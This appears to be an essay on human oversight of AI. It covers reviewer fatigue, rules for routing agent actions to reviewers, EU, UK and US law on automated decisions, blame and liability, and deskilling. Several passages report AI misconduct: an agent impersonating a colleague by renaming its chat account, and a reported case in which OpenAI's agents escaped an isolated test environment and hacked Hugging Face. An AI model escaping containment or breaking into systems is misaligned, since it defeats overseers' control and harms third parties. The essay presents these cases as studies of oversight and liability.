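The small model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so reviewing its real work would have wasted money at these prices, but Lijo could know this only after checking all 140.

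### Limited attention as a model

The rule for when a review is worthwhile treats each review separately, but a reviewer's attention to one request may depend on how many came before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with a program that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends those above a cut-off to a person. If the reviewer's capacity is 50 reviews, they catch every dangerous action in the first 50. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

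Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the person reviewed all 125, 39% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 22% when the person reviewed only the riskiest 90 (72%). Any dangerous actions among the other 35 ran without review, but the person was more alert when reviewing the 90.

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption. The result follows from it, so it isn't evidence that people behave this way. Real reviewers also don't start out perfect. Suppose they began by catching 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, and then declined in the same proportions as in the model. They would stop about 13% of the danger with the better cut-off and 10% if they reviewed everything. Sending fewer requests would still be better, but most of the danger would get through either way.

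More sophisticated systems decide case by case whether a tired person or an AI is more likely to be right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained one to consider both the difficulty of an image and the number of images the person had already classified. They tested it only with simulated reviewers. It beat methods that treat a person as equally reliable all day, by about four percentage points when the reviewers tired quickly. It also did better when the reviewers' fatigue followed a curve from real mammogram readers, whose detection of abnormal scans fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

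Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, came closer to a test with people by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled images. Their system learns how a person's accuracy changes during a session and can adjust to whether recent answers were right. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a method that ignores time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In their simulations, most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session the person's accuracy usually fell, and withholding the feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

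A replay can't show what would have happened if the system had given people fewer images, which might have kept them fresher. If a live system stops sending cases to someone who is tired, it also gets no new answers that would show the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending that person a case to check.

### Rules for choosing what reaches a person

If reviewers' attention is limited, a team needs a rule for choosing what they review. Five common rules fail in different ways, and researchers have tested few of them on people.

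| Rule | What goes to a person | What it misses | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Actions that a model rates as dangerous | Dangerous actions that look ordinary | Yes, in Yan's study |
| Irreversibility | Actions nobody can undo, such as payments | Reversible mistakes that spread | Apparently not by itself |
| Consequence of the whole workflow | Actions that break a rule in combination with earlier ones | Effects that the monitoring program doesn't record | Only how to display the consequence |
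| Uncertainty | Work the AI is unsure about | Confident mistakes | Not in the studies below, which assume how well reviewers do |
| Random audit | A sample of everything | Most individual errors | Apparently not for agents |

The risk-based rule in Yan's study selected every overreaching action for review, but participants still approved nearly half of them, which limited how much the rule helped.

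Asking a person only about irreversible actions keeps the number of requests low, but it relies on someone noticing and undoing any other mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone could have reversed the renaming in seconds, but nobody did. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

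Judging the whole workflow should catch violations in which each step looks reasonable. Hossain and colleagues built a monitoring program that records which files an agent used to make each new file, and treats the new file as if it might contain anything sensitive from those sources. It classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so gaps in the record don't count as evidence of safety. Participants still struggled with the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Some saw a combined statement of the consequences and others an ordinary log, and they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both conditions. Those numbers are small, but the combined statement should have helped most in these cases.

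Using an AI's uncertainty to choose which answers a person reviews works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a cut-off went to a hypothetical clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability requirement, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

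The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers chose cut-offs that gave an estimated 81% on half of the cases, to leave a margin for the final test on the other half. If they had picked answers at random, they would have had to send roughly 48% of each system's answers to review to reach 81%. Using stated confidence to choose answers therefore saved a moderate amount of review for GPT-5.4 and considerably more for Sonnet 5.

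No clinician took part, however. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. The answers an AI is unsure about may also be harder for clinicians, in which case a hospital would need more review than these figures suggest. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which chooses cut-offs for a fixed review budget, assumes reviewers never make mistakes.

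Random audits can find mistakes that the other rules miss, because any action could be selected. They prevent few errors directly, since someone who audits 2% of an agent's actions will see about 2% of the bad ones. They are mainly useful for measuring how often the system fails. However, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that auditing each output once generally can't establish a system's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the auditor is.

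EduPanel's experts caught 44% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct items. Auditors with the same rates would flag 10.7% of an AI's work if it was wrong 2% of the time and 13.4% if it was wrong 10% of the time, so a fivefold difference in error rates would look small. To correct for this, a team can measure an auditor's own error rates on a small set of cases whose right answers several experts have agreed on.

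A team can also combine the rules. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its public interface, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes about eight that nobody can undo. At half a minute per decision, a person could review those eight and 30 others chosen at random in about 20 minutes, while an automated check handled the rest. The random sample would include only about 3% of the harmful actions that could still be undone, so the team would have to rely mostly on the automated check to catch those. Reviewing the sample would help the team learn how often that check was wrong.

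## What the law requires of human oversight and who answers for failures

A team can avoid most review work by giving its reviewers only the riskiest cases and a random sample. But if the cases are decisions about people, such as loans or benefits, the law may treat every unreviewed case as an automated decision, which is subject to separate rules. Several legal systems now use roughly the same test, known as meaningful human involvement. A review counts only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

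### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan or a benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

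Adding a person takes a decision outside Article 22, but a token reviewer isn't enough. European regulators' guidelines call for someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that organisations therefore have an incentive to build a person into the process. A careful reviewer helps applicants, but if the review is only nominal, they may get neither a real human decision nor the rights that come with an automated one.

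The EU's Court of Justice closed one way around the rule in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only a general outline. It said the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the lending decisions. The applicant couldn't get the details from the lender either, because a lender can't explain a score that another company calculated.

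The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even when nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. Bank staff may have been involved in the refusals, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. A loan officer who must sign each refusal is a gate by Baum and Laux's definitions, but that gate has little legal effect if the officer nearly always follows the score.

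As with permission prompts, though, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful loan officer would also rarely depart from an accurate score. A court could learn more by looking at cases where the score was wrong and asking whether the officer had any other information and ever acted on it.

In February 2025, the Court added a duty to explain. Rijo reports that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person, and that if it considers them a trade secret, it must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

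In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for unlawful automated decisions about its drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and those whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

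The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. Member states had dropped the idea from a draft compromise by early 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk AI includes systems that assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

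Some of these requirements are easier to meet formally than in practice. A supplier can add a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but incorrect advice has misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people see the same two photographs and make the same mistake.

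These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained how to comply or who the human should be. McClune writes that many companies give the job to an existing employee or to senior staff they dismissed and then rehired as contractors. The Act does make the organisation using the system responsible for choosing the person, but the complaint is fair in that the Act doesn't say how much oversight is enough. It sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on how many cases one person may review.

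### From prohibition to challenge in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people about those decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The earlier, tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

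The old rule usually required the organisation to involve a person before it made the decision, whereas under the new one a human may get involved only if the affected person objects. This costs less and lets reviewers concentrate on disputed cases, but it doesn't help people who don't realise the decision was wrong or are too ill or busy to challenge it.

The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, explains that a reviewer must consider the case before the decision takes effect, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion to change the result. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

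Spot-checking some decisions doesn't add human involvement to the rest either. If software decides 1,000 claims and staff check 50 at random, the other 950 remain solely automated. The audits recommended for measuring an AI's error rate are still worth doing.

Ministers can also decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions on technologies that people can't practically influence. The ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from mid-November, it still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

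Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stricter rules. It concluded in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. That standard is demanding, since doctors who recorded their own judgement first still abandoned correct answers when a failing AI disagreed. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

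The committee called for an AI law that would require high-risk systems to be approved before use. Organisations would also have to disclose and explain their use of systems with significant effects, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

### Federal guidance and California's rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. M-25-21, guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train their operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.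 An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test for businesses. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, a business that uses the system for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, must notify them beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties apply from 1 January 2027.

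### One benefit decision

Suppose a woman who earns £1,400 a month claims housing support from her council, which sets a monthly income limit of £1,600. Her employer pays her on the first of the month and, because of a bank holiday, pays the next month's wages early, on the 31st. The council's software adds both payments together, records an income of £2,800 and recommends refusal. A caseworker has to confirm or change the recommendation.

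| What the caseworker needs | The review fails if | The review can work if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows only "income above limit" | The caseworker can see both payments and their dates |
| Competence | The caseworker assumes £2,800 is a normal month's pay | The caseworker knows that the software totals payments by calendar month |
| Time | The caseworker has 60 claims to finish that day | The caseworker can set the claim aside and ask the employer |
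| Authority | Only a manager can depart from the recommendation, and managers discourage it | The caseworker can approve the claim |

A review that meets three of these conditions can still be worthless. For example, a caseworker with plenty of time and full authority has no reason to question the £2,800 if the screen shows only that figure.

European, British and Californian rules all address the reviewer's competence and authority in some form, but none sets a minimum time for the review. On timing, the ICO's draft covers only when the review must happen. Yet time is probably the easiest condition for a regulator to check. A reviewer who handles sixty claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of seven and a half minutes for each, too little to contact an employer and wait for an answer.

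The woman's rights also depend on where she lives. In the EU, a council that refused her without meaningful review would need a law authorising the automated decision, or another exception. From December 2027, its software would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. A British council could leave the decision to software if it provided the safeguards, unless it used sensitive data, such as details of a disability on which she based her claim. California's new rules would not help her because they apply to businesses, not government agencies.

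In September 2025, an Austrian court took a broader view of what makes human involvement real, in a case about software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to Shoosmiths, the court gave weight to training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, records, and a right to independent review. It also considered whether advisers discussed the result with the jobseeker. In the housing case, such a conversation would probably be the fastest way to find the mistake, since the woman knows that her employer paid her twice.

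### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green concludes that all these approaches depend on people doing things that experiments suggest they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong.

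He also thinks the policies can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. An agency that wants to use an unreliable risk score can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the score leads to an unjust result, the agency and its supplier can blame that official for failing to overrule it. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might have had to justify using the score or stop using it.

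Green would therefore make agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject the system.

The council could test its caseworkers' review of the housing software by giving them old claims with known answers, including some wrong recommendations, to work through at their normal pace. Their detection and false alarm rates would show whether their review was likely to reduce errors. If caseworkers who saw only the total income missed nearly every case of double pay, the council would have to change the screen or find another safeguard before it refused anyone.

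This would be a large improvement on asking whether a person was present. But it would be expensive, and the evidence would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the software or the council cut its staff. A small council might be unable to run a good test, and a public hearing might attract few people able to criticise the test. Delaying a new system can also do harm if the existing process makes more mistakes. Regular testing of the most consequential systems, perhaps shared among councils that use the same software, seems more realistic than a full study of every tool.

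Other proposals also shift the burden to institutions. Crick cites work by Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, on how competence, incentives and organisational capacity determine whether oversight is real or a formality. The Joint Committee's prior-approval system would resemble Green's if the regulator required evidence about reviewers as well as the software.

### Reasons for a human decision that don't depend on accuracy

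Some people would still want a human decision-maker even if tests showed that software made fewer mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, points out that a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, slowing it down or treating the affected person with dignity. A caseworker who catches few errors may still be good at explaining a refusal.

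A person can also use discretion in cases the rules didn't anticipate. If the woman missed the deadline for housing support because she was in hospital, a caseworker can see that the deadline wasn't meant to punish people like her. Software could include an exception for hospital stays, but only after someone had thought of it. But discretion also lets officials favour people they like, and two claimants with the same circumstances may get different answers.

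An appeal lets someone tell another person what the first decision left out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a deeper reason for wanting a human judge. They argue that in a democracy, the people who pass judgement should be liable to be judged in the same way. Software that decides who gets housing support can't meet that condition, because it will never need the support itself, as a caseworker might.

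Aziz Huq takes the opposite view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human decisions can also be opaque, biased and hard to challenge, so he thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. This is a strong reply to concerns about accuracy or equal treatment, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about role reversal, which would apply even to a perfect machine.

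But the arguments from dignity and discretion don't justify a reviewer in name only. Someone who approves a refusal in ten seconds without speaking to the claimant hasn't listened to her or used any discretion. If the council employs a person for these reasons, it should measure whether claimants get a hearing and an explanation they understand, as well as how many errors the person catches.

### Oversight as a set of relationships

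Banks (2026) thinks the laws focus too narrowly on the official and the machine. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, she argues that a professional's ability to oversee an AI system depends on relationships with colleagues, with the developers and with the people affected by the decisions. A caseworker hears from a colleague or a claimant that the software mishandles early wages, and can get it fixed only if the developers listen.

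AI may weaken some of these relationships. Banks suggests that a confident risk score or a well-written answer can discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. She cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. An official who gets used to agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

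Her essay doesn't test whether stronger relationships would catch more errors, and a legislator can't order colleagues to trust one another. But the law could easily require some of the practices it implies, such as having councils hold a weekly meeting about disputed recommendations, give staff a direct way to report faults to the supplier, and have caseworkers talk to claimants before refusing them. The Austrian court's interest in discussions with jobseekers indicates that a judge can take such arrangements into account.

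### The moral crumple zone

Rules that require a human overseer also affect who takes the blame for failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a failure on someone who had only limited control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

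The best-known test of the idea is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was looking down for most of the few seconds before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger but then waited a second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. The warning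 sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber had made other decisions that increased the risk. It disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system whenever its own software was driving. A few months earlier, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left nobody to notice if the operator stopped watching.

Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

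Elish's idea fits how the criminal law divided the blame, but fits Vasquez's own conduct less well. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. They also found that her phone had been streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to address the complacency that automation produces, and Arizona's transport department for inadequate oversight.

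Vasquez can therefore share the blame even if Uber was better placed to prevent the crash. Uber could have predicted that someone sitting alone for hours in a car that mostly drove itself would sometimes stop watching, and it could have restored the second operator or the emergency braking. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family and Arizona suspended its tests, but no executive faced a criminal charge for removing those safeguards.

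Experiments suggest that the public might divide blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed the one that did. When both did, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty software. However, the participants read short invented cases, and jurors who heard weeks of evidence about a company's decisions might judge differently.

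The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have proposed a standard that would help to avoid this outcome. Crick describes their 2018 paper, which argues that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A company can't meet that standard just by naming someone. At Amazon, an employee answers for any outage caused by an agent acting on their behalf. That may be reasonable if the employee chose the agent's task and permissions, but if a manager imposed the agent and a central team set its permissions, the employee could easily become a crumple zone.

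### When nobody approved the action

An organisation is usually responsible for what its AI agent does, even when the agent runs without approvals and no individual is obviously to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees, after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar warning from British regulators that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously.

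Holding the user responsible is simple for the person harmed, who normally knows which airline or council they dealt with. But it can be unfair to the user if the fault lies in a model that only the developer could have tested or corrected. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and less ability to spot the risks. It would place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

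That principle can apply to more than one party. When a council buys a benefits system, the developer is best placed to correct how the software adds up wages, and the council is best placed to notice that its caseworkers have too little time. Each could reasonably be responsible for the part it controls, as Uber and Vasquez were. The SCHUFA judgment applied this kind of reasoning to credit scores by making the company that calculated the score answer for it.

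Sometimes nobody may be liable. Suppose a small firm's agent, built on another company's model, deletes a stranger's files. The firm can argue that it took reasonable precautions, the developer can argue that the firm configured the agent badly, and the victim may be unable to prove that either was careless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A legislature can close the financial part of this gap by making the user or the developer pay regardless of fault, much as employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work. The victim is then compensated even if no person deserves moral blame.

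The EU's revised product liability law treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have to apply the law to new products from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not an unfairly refused loan or benefit. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases involving AI.

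### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit may show how far a developer is liable for actions that no person approved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI was at fault in how it set up and supervised its tests, so the case doesn't depend on finding an employee who authorised the attack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The safety board made much the same criticism of Uber, but Bonta is suing the company instead of prosecuting the person nearest the failure.

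The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. It also accuses the company of using unfair business practices, misleading the public about safety and obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

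Foreseeability will probably be central. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This would be strong evidence of foreseeability if many of those incidents came before the July attack, but much weaker if most came later.

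OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. The comparison with other companies could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also make it harder to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

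Public nuisance claims against companies have had mixed results. A California appeals court upheld one in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a claim over opioids, because it thought nuisance law shouldn't govern how a company makes and sells a lawful product. The lead paint case is the more relevant precedent for a California court, but Bonta would still have to prove what OpenAI knew.

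A ruling could establish that a company can be liable for how it supervises its agents, even if no employee approved what the agents did. It wouldn't settle how to divide liability between developers and their customers, because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test.

If Bonta wins, the judge will also have to decide what counts as proper oversight. Johnson reports that METR and others testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to the models themselves. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through when they had to approve every action, so requiring human approval may be less effective than it sounds. An order to isolate test systems properly and have outsiders try to break out of them would depend less on someone noticing a dangerous command in time.

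## Effects on people's skills and on their control over decisions

Legal tests for human oversight include whether the reviewer is competent, but competence can fade. A caseworker who has spent three years confirming a program's recommendations may no longer be able to assess a housing claim alone, and a new colleague may never have learned how. Handing work to a program can therefore weaken the human check on it, even when the reviewer's formal role stays the same.

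### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noticed that designers often automate a process because they think its operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. As the system improves, the operator gets less practice, but the remaining emergencies require more skill than normal operation.

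In her account, physical control skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who takes over may make the process oscillate and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy handling caused it. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what was happening, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

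Watching the machine doesn't keep people prepared. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. She also points out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions. The best automated systems may need the most spending on operator training because they give people the least practice.

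Later research supports her claims about thinking better than her claims about physical skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is a concern for people who oversee AI agents, because their work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

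### Losing a skill and never learning it

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Two recent studies look at people who already have a skill and people who are trying to acquire one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

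| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one precancerous growth found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points between the first two rows is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. The bottom row also gives some reason to doubt that using AI caused the fall. AI assistance usually raises detection, yet doctors found fewer growths with the AI on than they had before it arrived. Either they had got worse by more than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as workload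 or a different mix of patients, had lowered detection.

Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures to lose their skill. If the AI caused the drop, a change of habit seems more likely than forgetting. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth might search the screen less actively without the AI. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, though the study didn't test whether the doctors recovered.

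In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they knew was coming. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

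People who used the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. They also ran into fewer errors, with a median of one, compared with three in the group without it. That group probably learned what the quiz tested by getting stuck on errors and working out why.

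Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged under 40%. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. Each group had two to seven people, and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have chosen the approaches that scored higher. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a year later. Anthropic sells coding agents and the result is awkward for it, so bias in its favour is less of a worry than usual.

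### Comprehension debt and cognitive surrender

Osmani calls one of these effects "comprehension debt", meaning the growing gap between the code that exists and the code the developer understands. Suppose the developer of the online shop accepts fifty fixes from an overnight loop without reading them, and every fix works. The gap causes no trouble until customers report a fault that the agent can't repair. The developer then has to learn how fifty changes fit together before starting to fix the fault, probably while the shop is losing money.

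A team can accumulate the same debt. Lulla and colleagues relate the term to "cognitive debt", software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's name for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey distinguishes this from "intent debt", the loss of the reasons behind the system. Writing down why the payment code is off limits would reduce the intent debt but wouldn't help anyone understand the code.

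"Cognitive surrender" is the habit of accepting whatever the loop returns without forming an opinion about the work. It goes further than automation bias because the person no longer has a view for the machine to override. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave measured something similar in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They gave participants an optional AI assistant and secretly controlled whether its answers were right or wrong. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Many of the people it misled would have solved the puzzle alone.

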